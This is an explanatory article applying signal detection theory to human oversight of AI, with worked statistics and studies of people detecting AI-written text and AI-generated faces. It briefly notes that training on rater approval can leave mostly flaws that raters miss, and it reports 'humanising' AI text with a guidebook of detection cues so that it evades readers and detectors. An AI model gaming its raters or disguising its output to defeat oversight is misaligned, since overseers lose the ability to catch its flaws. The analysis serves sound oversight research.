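# What human failure to spot flaws tells us in AI oversight

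## How much a failure to find flaws can prove

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people check what AI systems produce and step in when something is wrong. These raters may be crowd workers paid by the item, ordinary users, or experts in the subject. They look for flaws, which are defects that make an output wrong or unfit for its purpose, whether or not anyone notices them. A rater who reports no flaw passes the output.

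When a reviewer finds no flaws in an AI's output, the output may be sound or the reviewer may have missed a flaw, and the record is the same either way. This matters because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against AI's risks. Researchers and companies also cite the fact that experts found nothing wrong with an output as evidence that it is probably good.

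When raters pass nearly everything an AI system produces, there are four main explanations:

- The outputs have no flaws, or very few.
- The raters have low sensitivity. Flawed and sound outputs look much the same to them.
- The raters have a high criterion. They notice signs of trouble but want more evidence than they have before they will report it.
- Something selected the outputs for their ability to pass. A developer may have trained the model on raters' approval, for example, so that the remaining flaws are mostly ones that raters miss.

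*Statistical significance and its critics* describes a general mistake in which people treat a failure to find evidence against a claim as evidence for it, although the test may have had little ability to find any. Finding no flaws is good evidence that there are none if the search would very probably have found one. So how much a pass proves depends on how the raters would have judged a flawed output. Measuring that requires ground truth, which means knowing which outputs are flawed from a source other than the raters being tested.

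### Separating ability from readiness to report

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for this. It came out of 1950s engineering work on signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists then used it to study whether people could detect faint tones and dim lights. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in lie detection, jury decisions, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection. In all of these, an observer must tell "signal" from "noise" using uncertain evidence.

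For AI oversight, take the flaw as the signal. Suppose a rater reads a batch of AI-written summaries, some of which contain a factual error. Each summary leaves the rater with some amount of suspicion, which the theory treats as a single number. Flawed summaries raise more suspicion on average, but a clumsy sound summary may look worse than a fluent flawed one. A graph of how often each level of suspicion occurs therefore has two overlapping bell curves, one for sound outputs and another, further to the right, for flawed outputs. Somewhere along the axis the rater has a cut-off, the criterion. The rater flags any output whose suspicion exceeds it and passes the rest, which gives four outcomes:

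| | Rater flags the output | Rater passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is flawed | Hit | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the rater flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the rater flags. These two numbers describe the rater's performance completely, since the share of flawed outputs the rater misses is 1 − H and the share of sound outputs the rater passes is 1 − F.

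To get from the two rates to the two curves, convert each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Thus z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The criterion lies −z(F) standard deviations above the average sound output, and the average flawed output lies z(H) standard deviations above the criterion. Adding these distances gives the gap between the curves, which is the rater's sensitivity:

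d′ = z(H) − z(F)

At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the rater cannot tell flawed from sound at all. The position of the criterion, as its distance from the midpoint between the curves, is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the rater is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that the rater flags readily. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the curves are two standard deviations apart and the criterion lies half a standard deviation left of the midpoint. The rater flags 93% of the signals and 31% of the noise, and from these rates the formulas give d′ = 2 and c = −0.5.

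As the criterion moves from right to left while the curves stay fixed, H and F both rise from 0 to 1. Plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which contains every combination of hits and false alarms open to a rater of that sensitivity. The area under this curve (AUC) runs from 0.5 for a rater who cannot discriminate to 1 for a perfect one, and it does not depend on where the criterion is. Under the assumptions above, it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ turns a z-score back into a proportion. A d′ of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92.

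Percent correct, the measure most people would use first, combines the two quantities. An article on the theory in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, compares two people in a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, so 84% of the answers are right. The other has H = 0.98 and F = 0.50, so 74% are right. Both have a d′ of 2.0 and differ only in how readily they call a face familiar, even though percent correct makes the first person's memory seem better.

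The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters because the remedies differ. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this usually happens because the inspectors' criterion changes, and the remedies that work for this would fail if their sensitivity were falling. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe radiologists in the 1940s who disagreed about the same X-rays, partly because they used different criteria. Once people understood this, hospitals could ask radiologists to go through all images with a low criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion.

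Landy shows in *Signal Detection Theory* that an observer who wants the best average result should set the criterion according to how common signals are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Rare signals and serious false alarms justify a higher criterion, while serious misses justify a lower one. Airport baggage screeners are pulled both ways, since bombs are very rare and missing one is a disaster. People tend to move their criterion in the right direction, but less far than would be optimal. For raters of AI outputs, the downside of flagging may simply be extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Bias in the Loop* that people reviewing AI suggestions accepted more mistakes when correcting them took more effort. That looks like a raised criterion, although a lower hit rate alone cannot establish it. If false alarms had stayed level while hits fell, the added effort would have lowered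 sensitivity too.

The theory has weak points that come up often with AI outputs. d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and have the same width, and a plain flag-or-pass task cannot test whether they do. Asking raters how confident they are helps, because each confidence level acts as a separate criterion and gives another point on the ROC curve. The problem is worse with raters who flag nothing, because H = 0 and F = 0 make both z-scores infinite and leave d′ without a determinate value. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers then set d′ to zero, but a perceptive rater with an extremely high criterion would produce the same data. Confidence ratings or a change of incentives might distinguish that rater from one who cannot detect the flaws, but collecting more passes under the same conditions will not.

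Definitions also vary between papers. Landy measures the criterion from the middle of the noise curve, so subtracting d′/2 gives the c above, and some authors leave out the minus sign. More confusingly, some papers swap signal and noise. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, which deals with whether sentences sound grammatical, treats the acceptable sentence as the signal. In a toy example there, H = 0.80 and F = 0.40. With the unacceptable sentence as the signal, the same answers give H = 0.60 and F = 0.20. d′ is 1.1 either way, but c changes sign, so a reader who missed the swap would mistake reluctance to call sentences unacceptable for eagerness to do so. From here on, the signal is always the flaw or, where people guess whether a human or a machine made something, machine origin.

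### Two outputs side by side

Many evaluations show the rater two outputs, one of them flawed, and ask which one it is. This is two-alternative forced choice. The rater no longer needs a criterion for flagging and can just pick the more suspicious of the two. Having a sound output to compare with also makes the task easier, by a factor of √2 in Landy's derivation, so the formula changes. If P is the proportion of correct choices,

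d′ = √2 × z(P)

A rater who picks correctly 76% of the time has a d′ of about 1.0. Putting H = 0.76 and F = 0.24 into the flag-or-pass formula would give 1.4, which overstates the rater's sensitivity. The proportion correct also equals the AUC, so percent correct is a reasonable measure here, with 50% as chance. Landy warns that people often favour one position, such as the second item shown, so experimenters need to vary the order.

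The formula requires that exactly one output in each pair is flawed and that the experimenter knows which. When raters choose the better of two outputs of unknown quality, their choices are preferences that can't be scored as right or wrong, so the formula has no proportion correct to convert.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule connects all this to the original question. The odds that an output is flawed, after a rater has passed it, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the share of flawed outputs that pass and divided by the share of sound outputs that pass. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio of a pass:

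(1 − H)/(1 − F)

A value of 1 means that the pass carries no information, and a value near 0 means that it almost rules a flaw out. Doctors use the same quantity for negative test results. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* gives it as one minus sensitivity, divided by specificity. (In medicine "sensitivity" is the hit rate, H. Here it always means d′.)

Take 1,000 outputs with a base rate of 20%, meaning that 200 are flawed before anyone checks them, and give them to four raters:

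| Rater | H | F | Flawed outputs passed | Sound outputs passed | Chance that a passed output is flawed | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptive | 0.80 | 0.10 | 40 | 720 | 5.3% | 88% |
| Unperceptive | 0.15 | 0.10 | 170 | 720 | 19.1% | 75% |
| Perceptive but reluctant | 0.15 | 0.0008 | 170 | 799 | 17.5% | 83% |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% | 80% |

For the perceptive rater, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. A pass therefore lowers the odds of a flaw from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 18, which cuts the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 5%. For the unperceptive rater, the ratio is 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, and the chance of a flaw falls only to about 19%. Out of 1,000 outputs, this rater flags 110, which might look like diligent checking, but only 30 of those are flawed.

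When 20% of outputs have flaws, a rater who passes everything is right 80% of the time, more often than the unperceptive rater who tries. An accuracy of 80% therefore means very little until one knows the base rate. By Landy's rule, a rater who wants as many correct verdicts as possible at this base rate should flag an output only when the evidence favours a flaw by at least four to one. The unperceptive rater, whose d′ is about 0.25, would practically never see evidence that strong, and so does best by passing everything. An employer who pays raters for accuracy could therefore end up rewarding them for flagging nothing.

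The reluctant rater has the same d′ as the perceptive one, about 2.1, but a much higher criterion. A pass from this rater is only slightly better evidence that an output is sound than a pass from the unperceptive rater. But about 97% of the reluctant rater's flags are correct, compared with 27% of the unperceptive rater's. If both adopted a neutral criterion (c = 0), the reluctant rater would catch 86% of flaws and wrongly flag 14% of sound outputs. The unperceptive rater would catch 55% and wrongly flag 45%, which is close to chance. Encouraging raters to flag more therefore helps if they are reluctant, but unperceptive raters would raise many false alarms and still miss almost half the flaws.

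A rater who gives more correct answers does not necessarily give more reliable passes. If 20% of outputs are flawed, an output passed by a rater who performs like the 84% person in the memory example would have a 4.5% chance of containing a flaw. With a rater like the 74% person, the chance would be about 1%. This rater lets very few flaws through because they flag outputs so readily, including half of the sound ones. That many false alarms may be impractical.

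These percentages depend on how common flaws are as well as on the rater. If half of all outputs are flawed, an output that the perceptive rater passes has an 18% chance of being flawed; if 2% are flawed, the chance is less than half a percent. H also depends on the kind of flaw. The same person may catch nearly every spelling mistake and almost no faulty inferences, so a pass is evidence only against the kinds of flaw that the rater would have caught. A kind of flaw that a group of raters nearly always misses is a blind spot of that group. If something has already removed the outputs that raters object to, a hit rate measured on ordinary flawed outputs is too high for the flawed outputs that remain.

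All of this requires H and F, which have to be measured on both outputs known to be flawed and outputs known to be sound. The OECS article calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on only one of the two. Ordinary oversight records usually contain only the share of outputs that raters flagged, which depends on the base rate, H and F together. For example, a perfect rater would flag 11% of outputs if 11% were flawed, the same share that the unperceptive rater flagged.

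### Three findings that are easy to confuse

Reports that "people found nothing wrong" with AI work can rest on different kinds of results. The simplest is that a rater approved an output. This is the case discussed above, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is.

Raters may instead give two sets of outputs, perhaps from a cheap model and an expensive one, about the same average score. Often the evidence for this is only that the difference was not statistically significant. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that this shows only an absence of evidence for a difference, which may be real but hard to detect with so few subjects or such variable data. A better method is an equivalence test, which starts from the largest difference that would be too small to matter and checks whether the data rule out anything bigger. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*,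 also recommends confidence intervals for this purpose, and Bayes factors for the stricter claim that there is no effect at all.

Even a perfect equivalence test, however, only compares scores. If the raters cannot see how one model is worse, they will give both models the same scores, and a larger sample will only confirm the tie more precisely. The statistical advice is sound protection against having too few ratings, but it does not address the problem that matters for oversight, which is that raters may be unable to perceive the flaw.

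The remaining result is that people took AI work for human work. Here the signal is machine origin, and a d′ near zero means that the raters could not tell whether a person or a machine had made the outputs. This does not directly measure quality. An essay with a false claim may easily pass as human, because people make mistakes too, and a correct proof may be obviously machine-made because of its style. But if AI work were worse in a way that raters could perceive, and they knew to expect this, they could use the difference to spot it. Chance performance is therefore some evidence that those raters see no large, consistent gap in quality, though there may be a gap they cannot see.

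### Qualities that depend on the rater

How strongly a failure to find flaws suggests that there are none also depends on the kind of quality being judged. Some qualities are a matter of how people respond. Prose is pleasant if readers enjoy it, and it is hard to see how a paragraph could be unpleasant if no reader ever found it so. Other qualities don't depend on the rater. A program that returns wrong results for negative numbers is defective even if a hundred engineers approved it, and running it on a negative number will show the defect.

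Some qualities, such as whether a text is boring, consist in how readers respond to it. If raters notice no defect in such a quality, that comes close to showing that there is none. It isn't proof, because raters may not report their real response, as when a bored reader is too polite to say so. Prose that crowd workers like may also annoy the novelists it was written for, and prose that people enjoy on a first reading may bore them by the tenth.

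Food has both kinds of quality. In *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, a judge has to tell a slightly rancid food from a fresh one that is easily confused with it. If nobody who eats the food can taste the rancidity, then it does not taste rancid, which is all that a producer who cares only about taste needs to know. But the tasters' failure to notice anything is weak evidence about whether the fat has oxidised, which is a question for a chemist. Many AI outputs also have both kinds of quality. A news article, for example, should be readable and true, and if readers report no problems, that is much stronger evidence that it is readable than that it is true.

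### Oversight when the flaw is unfairness

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to analyse human oversight as a whole. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, and that the theory helps to sort out what affects detection. Features of the task, the system or the person may change how well people can detect errors (sensitivity) or how readily they report them (response bias, which c measures). Gaube and colleagues have since built the idea into a broader framework, in which monitoring an AI system is a signal detection task. They also mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, an organisational pressure that would plausibly raise the criterion.

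Langer and colleagues count both inaccuracy and unfairness as errors. A classification is either accurate or inaccurate, but they point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before an output can be judged unfair. Without a standard, there is no fact about which outputs contain the signal, so there are no hits or false alarms to count. The choice of standard can also change the results. Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant, and the rejection is fair by a standard that looks only at qualifications but unfair by one that compares rejection rates between groups. A rater who flags the rejection scores a false alarm by the first standard and a hit by the second, so d′ may differ even though the rater's responses are the same.

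An experiment can avoid this problem by fixing the standard in advance. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) told participants that a company's supervisors decided on pay rises using three performance scores. The participants first learned a rule for who deserved a rise. They then saw many decisions, each with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and flagged those they suspected of bias. Decisions that broke the rule counted as signal and the rest as noise. This let the researchers measure effects on response bias and sensitivity separately, which a count of flags would have merged. Expectations about who typically suffers discrimination shifted the participants' response bias. Harm, meaning that someone was refused a rise, had a large effect on response bias and a small one on sensitivity.

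A limitation of this design is that the answer key comes from a rule the experimenters chose. Outside the laboratory, as Jakob and colleagues note, people often lack both a standard for fair treatment and cases to compare. Someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how the same official treats everyone else. The problem is worse with AI systems, because unfairness may exist only in the pattern across thousands of decisions. Even a highly skilled rater who reviews rejections one at a time could then find nothing wrong. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign group fairness to longer-term monitoring of aggregate data.

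Regulators checking whether oversight works face a related choice. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which take far more resources. A checklist can confirm that a trained person looks at each output and has the authority to stop it, but finding H and F requires giving that person outputs with known flaws and counting how many get through.

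## AI-written text: casual readers and practised readers

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, reports an early and much-cited test of whether people can recognise AI-written text. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news website and had models of several sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 people in the United States took a quiz on each model. For each headline, they read either the original article or the model's, then rated how likely it was that a machine had written it. The researchers excluded "I don't know" answers. Readers were right about the largest model's articles 52% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%), where guessing gives 50%. A second quiz, with articles of about 500 words,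 also gave 52%.

A low score like this could mean that participants were careless or unwilling to answer "machine". To check, the researchers ran the same quiz with a deliberately bad model, and those readers got 86% right. They also had a program pick the outputs, so nobody could choose the most convincing ones. Low sensitivity is therefore the most likely explanation. With machine origin as the signal, an accuracy of P converts to d′ = 2 × z(P) if readers see one text at a time, half of the texts are machine-written and readers favour neither answer. This gives a d′ of about 2.2 for the bad model's articles and 0.1 for the largest GPT-3 model's.

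OpenAI had deliberately tested average internet users, but many people took the result as a fact about the text. Even OpenAI's researchers called readers' inability to tell the difference "a potentially important measure of quality". *Language Model Behavior*, a 2023 survey of the field, reported the 52% under the heading "Model-generated text is difficult to distinguish from human-generated text", which omits who the readers were. But OpenAI's paper listed signs that could show an article was AI-written, including factual mistakes, repetition and non sequiturs, and added that readers often miss them. It also cited evidence that automatic detectors might do better than people.

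### Later studies and their readers

More recent studies seem to contradict each other:

- Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 participants label 500 texts in ten genres, half by people and half by language models. About 59% of the 7,943 labels that passed quality checks were right, with a slight lean towards "human". Two automatic detectors reached 88%.
- Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people, most of them European and university-educated. They concluded that people cannot reliably tell.
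- Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 students and researchers of language technology on texts in their native languages, nine languages in all. Their average accuracy was 87.6%.
- Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles. Five of them often used language models for writing work, and the majority verdict of those five was wrong on 1 of 300 articles.

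Put on one scale, the results look like this:

| Study | Readers | Machine texts by | Task | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | About 80 members of the US public | GPT-3 | One text | 52% | 0.1 |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 participants | Several models | One text | 59% | 0.5 |
| Loth and colleagues | 1,054 participants | Six models, up to GPT-4o | One text, slider | Not given | 0.1, very uncertain |
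| Russell and colleagues | Four people who did not use AI for writing | GPT-4o | One text | 52% | 0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues | Five people who often did | GPT-4o | One text | 95% | 3.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 language-technology specialists | 11 models, including GPT-4o | Mostly pairs | 87.6% | About 1.6 |

The d′ of 1.6 is rough because it treats every item as a pair and averages over very different tasks. One reader got 80.0% right on single Russian academic summaries, a d′ of about 1.7. Two readers got 79.7% right on pairs of Kazakh Wikipedia articles, but their d′ was only about 1.2 because comparing two texts is easier than judging one.

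Expertise did not always help. Wang and colleagues' reader of Russian news got every pair right, while their reader of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles got 50.7%. A single reader of short Arabic tweets also averaged 50%. That reader recognised 81% of the human tweets in the Gulf dialect but only 29% of the machine ones. The reader was therefore both poor at telling these tweets apart (d′ of about 0.3) and reluctant to answer "machine" (c of about 0.7).

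### One capable reader is enough

Russell and colleagues had two groups read the same 60 articles, 30 written by people and 30 by GPT-4o. The four readers with no experience of using AI for writing labelled 57% of the GPT-4o articles as machine-written, and 53% of the human ones. The five practised readers labelled 93% of the GPT-4o articles as machine-written, and 3% of the human ones. The articles contained the cues the five used, so a lack of cues cannot explain why the other four failed.

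Nobody can reliably tell from a text alone whether a human or a machine wrote it unless the two kinds of text differ. One observer who can do so is therefore enough to prove that a difference exists, but however many observers fail, their failure shows only that they did not find or use one.

Some AI models are also good at spotting AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell if a person or an AI had written the prose in each of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time on the same documents. Someone who tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that the human and AI texts were nearly indistinguishable.

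Russell and colleagues asked their readers to explain each verdict, which shows where the unpractised ones went wrong. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the practised readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The unpractised readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true. Yet their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, not far below the practised readers' 4.4.

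*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion by varying the readers' training rather than the texts. In the experiment, 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. A random half were told after each pair whether they had been right. Those without feedback got 55.4% right (d′ about 0.2), and those with feedback got 65.1% (d′ about 0.55). Because feedback was assigned at random, the improvement must come from what readers learned. Readers without feedback did worst when they felt most certain, scoring below 50% at the highest confidence level.

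"Reliably" is an important condition, because in a large group somebody will do well by luck. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 68 translators three Italian short stories, two by ChatGPT and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The average scores for the AI and human stories barely differed, but 11 translators clearly identified all three, which Farrell attributes to analytical skill. Another 9 clearly got all three wrong. Farrell suggests that all 20 noticed a difference and that their opposite verdicts cancelled out in the average. This is possible, but the evidence is weak, because if every translator had emphatically called each story "human" or "machine" at random, 8 or 9 would be expected to get all three right and as many to get all three wrong. With only one human story, a dislike of Moravia would also look like an inability to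 recognise human writing.

Ruling out luck requires testing the apparent experts again on new texts, as Russell and colleagues did. After one of their first five readers scored almost perfectly, they recruited four more people with similar habits, who also did well. That reader and the four recruits then judged 240 further articles.

The practised readers' success undermines the inference that if ordinary readers can't tell AI-written text from human writing, the two don't differ. It proves a difference only for the AI-written articles they read, not for GPT-3's articles from 2020, though it would be strange if a much weaker model had left fewer traces.

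### What a non-significant difference leaves open

Loth and colleagues' negative result has a different problem, which is that the study included few human-written fragments. Participants rated fragments on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average positions for machine and human fragments did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, because the study was mainly about differences between models. If the judgments followed the same mix, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned a human text.

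The paper reports a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which matches a shortcut formula for two groups of equal size. With groups of 46 and 2,272, the same test result implies a difference of about 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.42. If the slider tracks readers' suspicion, this difference is on the same scale as d′. The upper end of the interval would then correspond to about 58% correct in a balanced test, close to the 59% that Kalashnikova and colleagues' participants got. The two studies may therefore have measured much the same modest ability, even though only one of them found that people could tell which text was AI-written.

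An equivalence test would have shown this. Suppose a d′ below 0.2, or 54% correct, is too small to matter. In the usual test, performance counts as equivalent to chance if the 90% confidence interval for d′ lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. Here the interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.37, so the data don't establish whether people can tell human from machine text. If the same number of judgments had been split evenly between human and machine texts, the interval would have extended about 0.07 either side of the estimate, or somewhat more because some people gave several judgments. That would have been narrow enough to settle the question for a d′ near zero.

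By this standard, the GPT-3 experiment was better. Its confidence interval converts to a d′ between about −0.05 and 0.2, so it would narrowly pass the equivalence test. This is good evidence that its readers had almost no ability to recognise GPT-3's articles, but it doesn't show whether better readers could have.

The imbalance affects other findings too. Loth and colleagues treat the average score for each of the six models as chance performance because it was close to the midpoint of the slider. But the average for machine texts can't be used to measure discrimination without the average for human texts, just as H can't without F. They also found that people who reported more familiarity with fake news were more accurate (r = 0.35). When 98% of the texts are machine-written, someone can be accurate just by answering "machine" readily, so the correlation may reflect a lower criterion and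 no extra sensitivity. The counts are also puzzling, because 1,054 people judging at least five fragments each, as the paper describes, would have produced over 5,000 judgments.

Averages near the midpoint can also hide patterns, as they did in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026). Participants recognised 58.6% of AI-written fake items as machine-written, but only 44.6% of truthful AI-written ones. They may have been treating implausible content as a sign of a machine.

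People often mistake a non-significant result for evidence that readers cannot tell AI text from human text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 45 mental-health clinicians who "could not distinguish" AI advice from expert advice, a conclusion based on p = 0.27.

### Newer models and disguised text

The practised readers in Russell and colleagues' study judged text from models that are now about two years old, so their success might not carry over to newer models. People can also "humanise" AI text, either by rewriting it to remove the usual signs or by instructing the model to avoid them.

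Russell and colleagues tested both possibilities. Having a model paraphrase GPT-4o's articles made almost no difference. They then switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and finally had it write "humanised" articles, giving it a guidebook compiled from the readers' own descriptions of the signs they looked for and telling it to avoid them. The majority verdict was right on all 60 articles in this last batch, half of which were humanised. But one of the five readers, who had caught 93% of the paraphrased articles, caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the humanised ones. This reader had been taking contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. The majority verdict stayed accurate because the five relied on different clues, such as the flow of an article or how natural its quotations sounded.

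When Wang and colleagues' readers wrote new prompts to disguise AI text by closing the gaps they had noticed, average accuracy fell to 72.5%. If the judgements are treated as pairs, sensitivity (d′) fell by roughly half, from about 1.6 to 0.85. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, the research group Epoch AI found that automatic detectors also did worse: they were nearly perfect under standard conditions but missed 13% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author. Humanising AI text clearly reduces sensitivity, though it did not eliminate it in these tests.

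A falling score could mean that machine text has become more like human text, or that readers are still looking for old signs. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, used signal detection theory to separate these possibilities in a version of the Turing test. Each of 3,824 people read a short story about a social situation and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by an AI. Half had to pick the AI's answer and half the person's. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to find the AI's answer from 12 features, including length, typing errors and punctuation. This measured how much information the answers contained about which one was the AI's, whether or not anyone used it.

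Interrogators beat chance with both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues applied the flag-or-pass formula to a choice between two texts, so dividing their figures by √2 makes them comparable with the others here:

| Who judged | d′ for GPT-4's answers | d′ for GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People asked to pick the AI's answer | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| People asked to pick the person's answer | 0.78 | 0.19 |
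| Statistical model | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The statistical model's figures come from its accuracy, which was 98% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones, but they still contained far more information about their origin than people used. One reason is that people kept treating length as a sign of AI, although GPT-5's answers were not conspicuously long as GPT-4's had been, and made little use of the signs that remained, which were denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. When asked to pick the AI's answer, people who often used chatbots did better and relied on the right signs. GPT-5, acting as interrogator, had a d′ of about 1.5 in both tasks. That is probably an underestimate, because the researchers calculated d′ from small groups of answers with a correction that lowers high scores.

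For the newest models, the evidence comes from automatic detectors, and it follows a similar pattern. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on mathematical writing by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, flagged at most a quarter of the passages. The researchers' own detectors also did clearly worse than they had on older models. They improved markedly after retraining with 1,150 passages from the new models, about 1.5% of the training data, which shows that the new models' writing contained usable signs the detectors had missed.

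There may not always be a difference between AI-written and human-written text. But to show that it had disappeared, researchers would need a precise null result from the best available observers, after those observers had had time to learn the new model's writing patterns. Tests on casual readers cannot show this, and they become less informative as new models stop producing the signs people know.

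### Detectable does not mean worse

Text is not flawed just because a machine wrote it. Zhao and colleagues used only answers that had earned full marks, so interrogators could not identify the AI by looking for mistakes. They could identify GPT-5 partly because it made fewer typing errors than people do.

Casual readers often confuse a text's origin with its quality. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, readers without feedback were far more likely to identify the human passage when they found it easier to read than the AI one, which suggests they tended to assume that the more readable passage was human. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study of poetry in which readers identified authorship correctly only 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

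Readers don't always prefer the human text when they choose directly, either. Wang and colleagues' readers chose it in about half of cases. They mostly chose the human text in datasets where they could easily tell which was which, but where they couldn't, they chose the machine text at least two thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect a bias towards fellow humans. But the human texts may also have been easiest to recognise where they were better, as with the Chinese student essays, whose machine versions readers found shallow and repetitive. Since readers could often guess the source before choosing, the data can't separate these explanations.

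Readers' preferences also depend on how the AI text is produced. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing compared excerpts in which trained writers and AI models imitated the same authors, without knowing which were which. When the models had only instructions and examples, the readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers trained the models further on an author's complete works, the same kind of readers favoured the AI, by odds of about 8 to 1 for faithfulness to the author's style and nearly 2 to 1 for the quality of the writing.

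## AI-generated faces: when observers score below chance

Casual readers mostly score at chance or a little above it when they try to spot AI-written text. But ordinary people do clearly worse than chance with some AI-generated faces, because they call these faces real more often than they do photographs of real people. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary people with super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces.

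The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from photographs. The real faces were photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection also used to train StyleGAN3. There were 80 faces of each kind. Participants saw them one at a time and answered "real" or "not real". In a second experiment, other participants saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and had to pick the synthetic one.

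Gray and colleagues tested two groups of ordinary people. One group was paid participants from a recruitment website. The other was unpaid volunteers who came from the same database as the super-recognisers but had scored close to average on earlier face tests. The researchers also gave new groups of paid participants and super-recognisers about five minutes of training before the same tasks.

| Group | Synthetic faces caught (one face) | d′ (one face) | c (one face) | Correct choices (two faces) |
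|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid participants | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 42% |
| Average-scoring volunteers | 30% | −0.47 | 0.38 | 42% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 54% |
| Paid participants, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% |

Reluctance to answer "not real" does not fully explain the 30% hit rate. All three untrained groups did lean towards "real", but that lean would lower hits and false alarms together. The paid participants' d′ and c imply that they rejected about 28% of the synthetic faces and 46% of the real ones. (The 28% differs slightly from the 31% in the table because d′ and c are averages over people.) In the two-face task, where a lean towards "real" cannot affect the score, ordinary people still picked the wrong face 58% of the time. Carelessness does not explain these results either, because it would push scores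 towards chance, not below it. The volunteers also took about as long over each face as the super-recognisers, and did no better than the faster paid participants.

### What a negative d′ means

At a d′ of −0.49, the curves for synthetic and real faces are as far apart as at +0.49 but in the opposite order, so the average synthetic face arouses less suspicion than the average real one. Observers detect a difference between the two kinds of face but misinterpret it. This result is not plausibly due to luck, because the 95% confidence interval for the paid participants is entirely below zero, from about −0.63 to −0.35.

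Reversing the paid participants' answers would therefore detect synthetic faces better than chance. Treating each "real" as "not real", and vice versa, would catch about 72% of the synthetic faces and wrongly reject 54% of the real ones, for a d′ of +0.49. In the two-face task, choosing the face they had rejected would be right 58% of the time. Their failure can't show that the faces are indistinguishable, because a group that is reliably wrong proves that a difference exists, just as one capable observer does.

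For oversight, below-chance judgments are worse than guessing. These observers accepted 72% of synthetic faces as real but only 54% of real ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, so a face is more likely to be synthetic after one of them has accepted it. If half of all faces are synthetic, acceptance raises the chance from 50% to 57%. Reversing the answers helps only if ground truth has already shown that people misjudge this kind of image. With images from another generator, it could turn correct judgments into wrong ones.

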